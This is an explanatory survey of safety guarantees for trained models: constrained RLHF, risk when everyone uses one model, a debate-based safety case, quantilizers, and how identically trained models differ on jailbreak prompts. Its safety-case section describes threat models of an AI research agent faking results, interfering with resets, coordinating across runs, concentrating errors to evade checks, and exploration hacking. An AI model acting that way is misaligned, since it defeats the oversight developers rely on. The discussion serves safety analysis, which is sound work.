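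The new result also covers problems with too many states to list. In one version, the rewards, costs and transition probabilities must be linear functions of known features, and the bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. The policy must also be a simple function of features. If it can't represent the ideal update exactly, the error in the final guarantee is proportional to the cube root of the mismatch, so a mismatch of 0.001 could add 0.1 before constant factors.

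These guarantees hold with high probability for the one policy that training returns, which is what a developer needs. But the bound on the number of episodes grows with the sixteenth power of an episode's length, so it can't serve as a practical training budget. In an experiment on a small artificial problem with 15,000 policy updates, regularization made the last policies much steadier across 30 random seeds. Tran and colleagues plotted individual runs because averaging over seeds can hide the oscillations. They leave neural networks to future work.

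### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained training to language models. People judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses separately, whereas in ordinary RLHF they compare overall quality and so have to weigh a helpful but dangerous answer against a harmless refusal. One model learns to predict a reward for helpfulness, and another learns to predict a cost that is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Training then maximizes the average reward while a multiplier keeps the average cost below a limit.

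Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They then replace it with a constraint on the average cost, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every response. This lets errors cancel out between responses as well as between training steps. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero. Their method includes a setting that makes the limit stricter, which leaves less room for errors to cancel out.

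Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the model. Human labelers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Each figure comes from a single model, so safer results at one training step can't offset harmful results at another. But many of the prompts were about dangerous topics, so neither figure estimates the rate of harm in ordinary use.

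Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights for the safety penalty, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and weights of 1 and 2 still gave worse results than a multiplier that changed during training.

These experiments came without a proof that training would converge. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove convergence for two related methods, but only on average over the policies from training. Their safety bound averages the violations first and then counts a negative average as zero, so slack in some policies can cancel violations in others. By that measure, the first eight policies in the toy example together have no violation.

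The bound also includes an error from human feedback that shrinks only if more people judge each comparison, however long training lasts. The faster method needs comparisons for every combination of state and action at every update. This was possible in the simulation, which had ten states, four actions and artificial raters, but it isn't for a language model.

### Optimistic updates for language models

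Li and colleagues adapt the optimistic method to safe RLHF so that the guarantee covers the last model from training. Their main theorem applies to idealized policies, which can give any probability to any response and can change their behavior on one prompt without affecting another. For these policies, the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. This distance combines the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the current one with the squared error in the multipliers.

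Besides Slater's condition, the theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the starting model gives every allowed response at least some minimum probability. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so for long responses this minimum has to be extremely small.

A real language model has a limited number of parameters, and changing them for one prompt affects its responses to other prompts. For such models, Li and colleagues prove the weaker result that the last model approaches a neighborhood of the solution. The neighborhood's size depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability. The proof also requires that small parameter changes have a limited effect on the response probabilities. The best policy often lies exactly at the safety limit, as it does in the toy example, so a policy in its neighborhood can exceed the limit.

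Theorems with weaker assumptions about the policy tend to give weaker guarantees. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat constrained training as a special case of a broader game. They prove that their methods approach a point where small changes bring little further improvement, though better policies may exist elsewhere.

Li and colleagues tested optimistic updates on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from safe RLHF. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable. The standard method became less safe, while the optimistic version met the average safety constraint and also earned a higher reward in the final evaluation. The experiment shows that optimism can help when training is unstable, but not how much a developer would gain over a standard method with well-chosen step sizes. Li and colleagues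 also replaced the theorem's updates with a common approximate training method and applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier.

### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) remove the changing multiplier in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They argue that the usual method guarantees safety only on average over training, and that averaging a large model's parameters isn't possible. Developers can average weights from the same run, but the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting model, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

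Their method maximizes

*R*(π) − λ max(0, *C*(π) − *d*)

with a fixed λ. Unlike the Lagrangian, this formula gives no credit for costs below the limit. In the toy example with λ = 2, the score rises with the chance of the risky answer up to 30% and falls after that, so the best policy is exactly at the limit. With the ordinary Lagrangian, every fixed price other than 1 leads to one of the extremes, 0% or 100%.

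Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this formula earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least *R*ₘₐₓ/ε. If the best policy under the formula exceeds the limit by *v*, its penalty is λ*v*. A policy within the limit has no penalty, so the policy that exceeds it must earn at least λ*v* more reward. If rewards are between 0 and *R*ₘₐₓ, the extra reward is at most *R*ₘₐₓ, so *v* is at most *R*ₘₐₓ/λ. The theorem also allows rewards as low as −*R*ₘₐₓ, so the difference in reward can be twice as large, and the same λ guarantees only that the excess is at most 2ε.

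This guarantee applies to a single policy, but only if that policy is an exact optimum, which neural network training rarely finds. A large penalty can also make the policy jump during training. In the toy example, ε = 0.01 requires λ = 100. With a step size of 0.001, the chance of the risky answer rises by 0.1 percentage points per step up to the limit, but the first step after it passes the limit lowers it by about 10 points. These jumps are mostly in the safe direction, but the final policy still depends on when training stops. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty chosen by experiment.

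They also replace safe RLHF's cost model, which learns partly from comparisons. They found that it often scored harmless responses as unsafe because of words such as "dangerous" or "unethical". Their own model learns from 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe.

Human judges compared the resulting language model with the safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred the new model's response in 677 cases and the older model's in 455. For helpfulness, they preferred the new model's in 602 and the older model's in 503. On 120 new prompts designed to get around safety training, the new model gave 106 safe responses and the older one 22, although these responses were scored with the new cost model. The two language models were trained with different cost models as well as different penalties, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from fixing the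 penalty.

### The average that remains

A last-iterate guarantee still limits only an average over prompts and sampled responses. An average harm rate of 1%, like model A's 20%, could come from a few prompts that always draw a harmful response. People trying to defeat the model's safeguards look for such prompts, and anyone who finds one can get a harmful response every time they use it.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to *Safe RLHF* that are meant to impose a stronger constraint. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. A constraint on the distribution can rule out cases like the one above, in which nine good scores make up for a very bad one.

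A limit on every response would be stronger still. Pandit and colleagues decided against one because training would then focus on the worst violation among all possible responses, which they expect would make training brittle. Such a limit also conflicts with Li and colleagues' proof, which requires every allowed response to keep a positive probability. The final model will therefore sometimes produce any harmful response that the developer hasn't blocked by other means.

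## Shared failures when everyone uses the same model

An average harm rate doesn't show whether a model harms its users one at a time or all at once. Suppose a million people will use a new model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden defect that harms every user. If each person received a separately drawn model, the expected number harmed would be 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. If everyone receives the same model, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody is harmed and a 0.1% chance that all million people are. Each person's risk is 1 in 1,000 and the expected number harmed is 1,000 in both cases.

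A developer could also draw several models independently and divide the users equally between them. All the options in the table have the same expected harm. The last two columns show how much worse or better each option is than drawing a separate model for each user, first for someone who dislikes inequality and then for someone who dislikes catastrophes.

| Models drawn | Chance that anyone comes to harm | Standard deviation of the number harmed | Badness, if inequality matters | Badness, if catastrophe matters |
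|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 31,600 | 0.5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.95 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 32 | 1 | 1 |

The inequality column uses Fleurbaey's criterion with the square root, and each person has a utility of 1 if unharmed and 0 if harmed. In the catastrophe column, harming 100 times as many people counts as 1,000 times as bad.

A single model never leaves some users better off than others, so someone who dislikes inequality should prefer it. Someone who dislikes catastrophes should prefer many models, though a thousand are nearly as good as a million. The ex ante and ex post sums rate all four options equally because they add up a separate term for each person, and each person's chances are the same under every option.

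### Inequality or catastrophe

Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for sharing risks equally conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. Suppose two people face independent risks of death that add up to 100%. If one of them bears the whole risk, exactly one person dies. If each bears half, there is a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance that one does and a 25% chance that both do. Someone who prefers the equal risks, and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, must therefore prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one death for certain. Someone averse to catastrophes would rather have the one certain death.

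The same conflict appears in a larger population. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, compare the certain death of one unidentified person among *N* with an independent 1/*N* risk of death for each person. With a million people, the independent risks give about a 37% chance of no deaths, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of more than one. By Keeney's reasoning, a preference for equal risks favors the independent risks, while catastrophe aversion favors the certain death.

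Most people Hammerton and colleagues surveyed showed catastrophe aversion. But in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich reviewed research from psychology, behavioral economics and the decision sciences and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it, so a developer can't assume that the public would rather spread harm out.

Each person's risk is 1/*N* under both options, so equalizing risk gives no reason to prefer either one. Keeney's conclusion depends on judging outcomes by the death toll alone. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, therefore distinguish the fairness of people's risks from the fairness of the eventual deaths, and evaluate both along with the number of deaths.

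Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that Keeney's proof also assumes independent risks, which limits its relevance to real catastrophes. If a fair coin decides which of two people dies, each has a 50% risk but they cannot both die, so equal risks are compatible with avoiding a catastrophe. Ensuring equal outcomes for two people who each have a 50% risk would require a chance that both die.

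Fleurbaey prefers the shared fate. He suggests that people find catastrophes especially bad because they imagine a disaster that also threatens later generations. If so, an evaluation should count those generations among the people affected, and it doesn't need a separate aversion to catastrophes. The same reasoning applies to a defective model. If an AI medical assistant gives 1,000 people bad advice, hospitals can probably treat them, but a million patients at once could overwhelm the hospitals and harm people who never used the model. This wider harm is a good reason to avoid relying on a single model, even for someone who cares only about the expected amount of harm.

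The case for a single model also depends on which people the comparison includes. If the million users live in a country of eight million, a defect that harms all of them still leaves them worse off than the other seven million. Separate draws are then only about 7% worse than a single model by the inequality measure, instead of twice as bad.

In *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) study risks in which each person either lives or dies. They find more ways to satisfy ex ante and ex post aims together than in the general case that Harsanyi's theorem covers. When the risks are independent, the reason is that lowering Ann's risk makes a lower death toll more likely whatever happens to Bob, so anyone who prefers fewer deaths will approve, however much they dislike inequality or catastrophe.

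This agreement can break down when users share a model. A developer using the inequality measure would choose one shared model with a 0.19% chance of a defect over separate models with a 0.1% chance each. A developer using the catastrophe measure would choose separate models with a 0.9% chance each over one shared model with a 0.1% chance. Both choices violate ex ante Pareto because they give every user a higher risk than the alternative. In the second case, each user's risk is nine times as high.

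### Low-stakes decisions

A developer can also limit a shared failure by replacing the model before it does much damage. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a setting as low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't do much harm, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write ρ for the most value that any single decision can lose and *k* for the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can retrain it. The setting is low-stakes if ρ*k* is small compared with the total value at stake.

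If the training objective is perfect, the system's total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most

O(ρ*k*√*T*),

where O hides a constant. The average loss per decision is then proportional to ρ*k*/√*T*, which approaches zero as the system makes more decisions. This is a bound on regret, and like the bounds for constrained training it permits bad decisions along the way.

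Suppose the system makes a million decisions and the developer can retrain it after every 100. If a bad decision costs at most $1, the formula gives a total loss of $100,000, leaving out the constant, or 10 cents per decision. After 100 million decisions, the average falls to 1 cent. If a bad decision can cost $1 billion, the formula gives $100 trillion for the first million decisions. The average still shrinks at the same rate, but that doesn't help much when the company could lose $1 billion, or patients could die, before the first retraining.

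Using one model for everyone can turn many small stakes into a large one. Suppose a million people each give the model ten tasks a day, a bad answer costs at most $1, and the developer retrains the model every night. If the answers fail independently, a day's total losses are usually close to their average. But if one defect can spoil every answer, the day is effectively a single decision with a ρ of $10 million. The condition also requires that no AI system can interfere with its own retraining or take control of resources before it is retrained.

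The √*T* rate comes from the theory of online learning, in which a system learns from each decision as it goes. The usual proofs require a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so for them the bound is an informed guess about how training will behave.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues apply the low-stakes condition to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They worry that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. In their plan, the agent works in an offline datacenter for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then sends back a paper. The company resets the datacenter before the next run.

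A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. This one is a sketch, and some of the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who gets the reward. Each system can point out the other's errors, so honest answers should win even on questions that are too hard for people to judge unaided. The safety case has four main claims:

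1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither side could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

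People often can't check the agent's answers directly, so the support for the limit ε′ is indirect. The developer would need a proof that debate gives almost the same answers as an exhaustive process that considers every argument and counterargument. That process would be far too impractical to run, so the developer would also need reasons to believe that it would usually find the truth.

Mistakes that remain after training add a term to Christiano's bound, which becomes O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*). If ρ is $1, *k* is 100 and ε′ is 1%, both terms are $1 million after 100 million decisions. After that, the new term is larger, and the average loss levels off at about 1 cent per decision instead of approaching zero. If ρ is $1 billion, the same error rate allows one potentially disastrous decision in every hundred.

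The fourth claim converts the error rate into a limit on sabotage. Since nobody knows which errors the training would miss, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses each one as harmfully as it can. They then argue that successful sabotage would take at least *Z* bad actions and that the agent can't take that many in one run. To support this, they propose calculating the expected number of bad actions from the error rate and the total number of actions.

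A limit on the expected number of bad actions may not be enough to prevent sabotage. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent takes ten bad actions per run on average. If errors were independent, about one run in four million would contain 30 or more. But an agent that concentrated its errors could take 30 bad actions in one run out of three and none in the others, with the same average. The developer would need a limit on errors within each run, or evidence that the agent can't concentrate them.

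Resetting the datacenter is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the resets. It might also coordinate across runs without communicating, because the same underlying system would make the choices each time.

The company also runs several debates on each finished paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate independently had a 10% chance of missing a flaw, all five of five debates would miss it in only one of 100,000 cases. But if the flaw exploits a bias that the judge has every time, five debates may be no better than one. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in judgment to cancel out over training, and are much more concerned about systematic ones.

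The safety case covers only low-stakes settings because two of its claims fail when the stakes are high. The first is that an error rate of ε is acceptable, which is false by definition when a few errors can be disastrous. The second is that continued training controls the error rate, which fails because the developer can't wait for a disaster and then correct the model. An agent that behaved well only during training could cause the disaster on its first opportunity.

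One idea for high-stakes settings is to debate many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. Buhl and colleagues think this might control the error rate but would only partly solve the problem that a single error can be disastrous. They also acknowledge that the case is weak with current techniques even when the stakes are low. For example, nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them.

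### Quantilizers

A developer could instead limit how strongly a system favors the actions that look best. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. Such a system might crash the market, because its goal gives no weight to the damage. The announcement introduces Jessica Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer.

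A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks these actions by how well they serve the stated goal, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. If *q* is 1%, each action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before and every other action becomes impossible. So no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/*q*, and for any cost that is never negative,

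expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the base distribution.

The developer doesn't need to know what the cost is or how to measure it. Suppose one human trade in a million causes a crash that costs $1 billion, and the others do no damage. The expected cost of a human trade is then $1,000, and the expected cost of the quantilizer's trade is at most $100,000. If causing the crash is the most profitable trade, a system that maximizes profit will always choose it, while the quantilizer chooses it, on average, at most once in 10,000 trades.

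This guarantee limits the expected cost to $100,000, but each actual trade costs either nothing or $1 billion. The bound keeps the chance of a crash low for a single trade, but it weakens as the quantilizer makes more trades. Over 10,000 independent trades, the chance of at least one crash could be as high as 63%. If the base distribution causes harm 2% of the time, a *q* of 1% gives a limit of 200%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%.

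Derandomization would remove the protection. A developer who replaces the draw with the highest-ranked action has built a maximizer again. Another fixed action might be safe, but finding it would require measuring the cost that the developer couldn't specify. Drawing one strategy and giving it to a million users keeps each user's risk within the bound, but if the draw picks a harmful strategy, all of them run it.

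### Learning when mistakes are permanent

Many learning guarantees assume that a system can recover from its mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can't recover from some mistakes but can ask a mentor what to do. The mentor could be a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor.

In this setting, catastrophe can become almost certain even as the average risk per step approaches zero. Suppose an agent takes *T* steps, each with a 1/√*T* chance of catastrophe. The risk per step is 1% for 10,000 steps and 0.1% for a million. But the chance of getting through all 10,000 steps without a catastrophe is 0.99^10,000, or less than one in 10^43, and the chance of getting through a million is smaller still.

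Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of safety instead of averaging them. If μₜ is the chance that the agent avoids catastrophe at step *t*, given that it has avoided one so far, its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of μₜ over all *T* steps. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of safety minus the agent's. They want regret to approach zero as *T* grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

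The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More precisely, using advice from situation *x*′ in situation *x* changes the chance of safety by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, for some constant *L*.

Even with this assumption, they prove that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose *L* is 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests for help. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them.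 Each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025%, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly avoid it.

The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor follows one of a limited class of policies. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret approaches zero for classes that are simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's advice. It asks for help at random on a small share of steps, and whenever the current situation is too different from any where the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

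The algorithm may take a very long time to become safe and independent. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on regret shrinks roughly like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) over *T* steps, and the bound on the share of steps with a request for help shrinks roughly like *T*^(−1/(4*n*+2)). Halving the bound on regret takes about 8 times as many steps when *n* = 1 and about two million times as many when *n* = 10. After a million steps, the bound on requests is 10% of steps when *n* = 1 and 72% when *n* = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

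This guarantee is also an expectation, taken over the algorithm's random choices and sometimes over the situations it meets. But the quantity being averaged covers the agent's whole run, so many safe steps can't make up for one disaster. The agent is only about as safe as its mentor, and Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding high-stakes applications that have no reliably safe mentor. If one agent acts for a million people, the bound limits the chance of a disaster but not the number of people it would harm.

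An agent can also be safe but useless, like a self-driving car that never moves. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) prove in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* that any algorithm with the safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor in the long run. Their "Heaven or Hell" example shows why the agent needs help. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't learn which is which without committing to one.

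The proof relies on the agent never observing how dangerous its actions are and learning only from the mentor's choices. The safety guarantee therefore holds for every kind of danger that changes gradually between similar situations, and the proof can treat a loss of reward in much the same way. The guarantee for reward is weaker, because the agent's total shortfall in reward can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the number of steps, whereas its total extra risk of catastrophe has to approach zero.

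## How much models from the same training recipe differ

Giving different models to different users spreads the risk only if the models fail in different ways. If every run of a training recipe produced the same model, deploying models from a thousand runs would be no safer than deploying one, and a guarantee about the average run would also hold for the deployed model.

Two models can have the same failure rate and still fail on different inputs. If each gives harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 test prompts, they may fail on the same 100 prompts or have no failures in common. A regulator who looks only at the rate would miss this difference, but it can determine whether a user who sends one of those prompts gets a harmful answer.

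### Decisions that depend on the training sample

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured such differences between classifiers. They trained many models by the same method, each on a random resample of the same data. A person's self-consistency is the probability that two of these models, picked at random, give her the same decision. If *B*₁ of *B* models accept her and *B*₀ reject her, it is

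1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁/(*B*(*B* − 1)).

With 100 models, a person's self-consistency is 1 if the models all agree, 0.82 if they split 90 to 10, and just under 0.5 if they split evenly. If the models split evenly on a person and a developer deploys one of them, that person gets a prediction that was decided by chance during training.

On the COMPAS reoffending data, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the rest about each of them. Nearly a quarter of the test set had a self-consistency close to 0.5. Yet the two racial groups had similar average error rates and similar self-consistency. A training method can therefore come close to group fairness even when the decisions about many individuals are almost random.

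Cooper and colleagues also conclude that most standard datasets in fairness research are close to fair after accounting for this arbitrariness. For part of their evidence, they average each group's error rate over all the models before comparing the groups, so opposite gaps can cancel out, as with the lender's lenient and strict models. On mortgage data from New York, the average false negative rate was 10.1% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and 9.4% for everyone else. Cooper and colleagues warn that there may be no single model with a gap as small as 0.7 points. On COMPAS and a German credit dataset, the group error rates of individual models varied widely.

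Their remedy is to let the models vote and to make no decision about anyone whose self-consistency is below a threshold such as 0.75. On the mortgage data, this gave a gap of 1.1 points among the people who received a decision. On an income dataset, the error rate was 8% among people who received a decision, compared with 17% for a typical single model and nearly 40% among people who did not receive one. But on COMPAS, the method would leave almost half of the people without a decision. Those people would need another procedure, such as a human decision or a lottery like the one Jain and colleagues tested.

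Resampling probably exaggerates how much retrained models differ, because each resample leaves out about 37% of the original cases. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much more agreement among models trained on the same data. They used prison records from Catalonia to build 78 simple scoring models of reoffending risk, with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

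Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that models agree. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about a person, *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about her, and total disagreement is highest when the errors are spread evenly over people. From this, Singh and Castillo derive a lower limit on agreement, which is 54% for 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of such models here. Agreement was higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes, and they disagreed mainly about people close to the cutoff. Singh and Castillo suggest that it also helped to require every model to have similar error rates across groups and never lower someone's risk score because of an adverse factor.

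They propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, which resolves disagreements in the prisoner's favor without a lottery. On the test data, this wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who didn't reoffend, compared with 43.0% for a typical single model. But it missed 31.1% of those who did, compared with 17.0% for the single model.

A developer can estimate the risk of training an unfair model by retraining many times. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) recommends resampling the data repeatedly, training a model on each sample and recording how unfair it is on data held back from training. If 200 of 1,000 such models exceed the permitted level of unfairness, someone who trains once and deploys the result has roughly a 20% chance of deploying a model that exceeds it.

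### Harmfulness across fine-tuning seeds

Retraining also changes how often a language model gives harmful answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, meaning they trained the existing models further on a smaller dataset. The data were ordinary questions and answers unrelated to safety. They repeated each run with five random seeds and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled.

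Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the widest of the many ranges that Fraser and colleagues measured, models that differed only in their seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. Part of this range comes from randomness in the answers, which alone could spread the scores of five identical models over about 5 percentage points. Even so, a researcher who fine-tuned only one model could easily credit a safety method with an improvement that came from the seed.

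### Which prompts get past a model

The experiment in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) best separates how often models fail from which prompts they fail on. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in text meant to get around a model's safety training. Chang and colleagues tested whether two models with the same training data and safety training would fail on the same jailbreaks.

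The experiment used 25 data recipes, each a collection of text with its own rules for filtering and mixing. For each recipe, it included three published models with 1 billion parameters, whose pretraining (the long initial training on text) differed only in the random seed. Two separate runs of the same safety training started from each of these 75 models, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated judge labeled each answer as a refusal or not.

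This gives each model a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates, and Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two lists for each pair of models. Adding the same amount to every rate on a list doesn't change the correlation, so it measures whether two models tend to refuse the same prompts, not whether they refuse equally often.

With only 20 answers per prompt, chance keeps even two identical models from correlating perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues correlated the rates from each model's odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers. They used a standard formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), to convert this correlation *r* into a reliability for all 20 answers. They then divided the correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if each model's two halves correlate at 0.90, its reliability is about 0.95,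 and an observed correlation of 0.90 between the models becomes 0.95.

The table gives the corrected correlations and two other measures of agreement. A prompt "works" on a model if the model refuses it at most one time in ten. Attack templates are wrappers that fit many different requests. The last column shows how often a template that leads another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model falls behind it on the other.

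| What the two models share | Correlation | A prompt that works on one also works on the other | The lead between two templates reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The three correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. Based on the squared correlations, one model's rates account for about 97% of the variation between prompts in another's if the models share a pretraining run, 66% if they share only a recipe and 61% if they share neither.

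Even the lowest correlation is high, partly because all the models tend to refuse the plainest requests and comply when the template is strongest. In one set of 1,212 prompts, the same templates and requests recur in many combinations, so Chang and colleagues could remove the average effect of each template and request, leaving each model's response to particular combinations. With those averages removed, the drop in correlation caused by a new pretraining run grew from 0.210 to 0.525 on these prompts.

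Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in average failure rate across models to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the safety-training seed. The 95% intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the recipe and 16% to 59% for the run), so the recipe may not matter more than the run. But the recipe clearly matters more for how often a model fails than one would expect from the small drop of 0.032. The safety-training seed also affects the average rate, although it hardly changes which prompts work best.

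A single model's rate typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differ from each other, so randomness in training can easily mislead someone comparing recipes' average rates. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduces the typical error to 1.99 points.

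These results also suggest that separate models would give users limited extra protection. Two copies of one pretraining run with different safety-training seeds would share nearly all their weaknesses. Separate pretraining runs would help more, except against the most effective prompts. The 10% of prompts that most often succeeded against one model succeeded only about 7% less often against another run of the same recipe, and about 8% less often against a model from a different recipe.

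### Repeating a run with the same seed

A developer who wants to keep the same model has to keep its weights, because repeating the training with the same seed can produce a different model. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original code, data and seed, which fixed both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Models built on the three runs correlated at only 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of that recipe than to the 0.985 for copies of one run. The seed doesn't control rounding differences in graphics processors (GPUs), which can lead to a different model over a long run. Runs that shared only the starting weights or only the data order were no more alike than runs that shared neither.

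All these models are small. The drop in correlation from a new pretraining run also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and again when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety-training data. For the one recipe they tested at all three sizes, the drop was about 0.21 in the two smaller models and 0.17 in the largest. It might be smaller still in the much larger models that companies deploy, but three runs at each size are too few to establish a trend. Testing this would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

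The automated judge also missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, but checking them lowered the estimate to 27.8%. The judge's errors don't seem to explain the main result, though. When two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models themselves, copies of one run still agreed with each other more than separate runs did, although the margin was uncertain.

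### Variation within one model

Some apparent differences between models come from the randomness in each model's answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. On average, 24.9% of requests got at least two different verdicts among "refuse", "partly comply" and "comply". This share depends heavily on the number of attempts, because a request with a 5% chance of an unusual verdict on each attempt has a 64% chance of producing at least one in 20 attempts. A stricter measure counts a request as unstable if its most common verdict covers less than 80% of the answers. By that measure, 6.7% to 12.0% of requests were unstable, depending on the model.

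Even at a temperature of zero, 5% to 12% of requests got different verdicts because of hardware rounding and an inconsistent judge. For one of the models, the verdict on a single answer matched the most common verdict 92.5% of the time across all temperatures.

The hardware and software that run a model can also change its decisions. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and had it make 204,204 decisions about people's income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. A faster, less precise arithmetic setting changed 41 decisions on one GPU and 39 on another, but only about 22 decisions changed on both. No fairness verdict changed under the tests they had planned in advance. Here too, the group rates were much more stable than the list of people affected.

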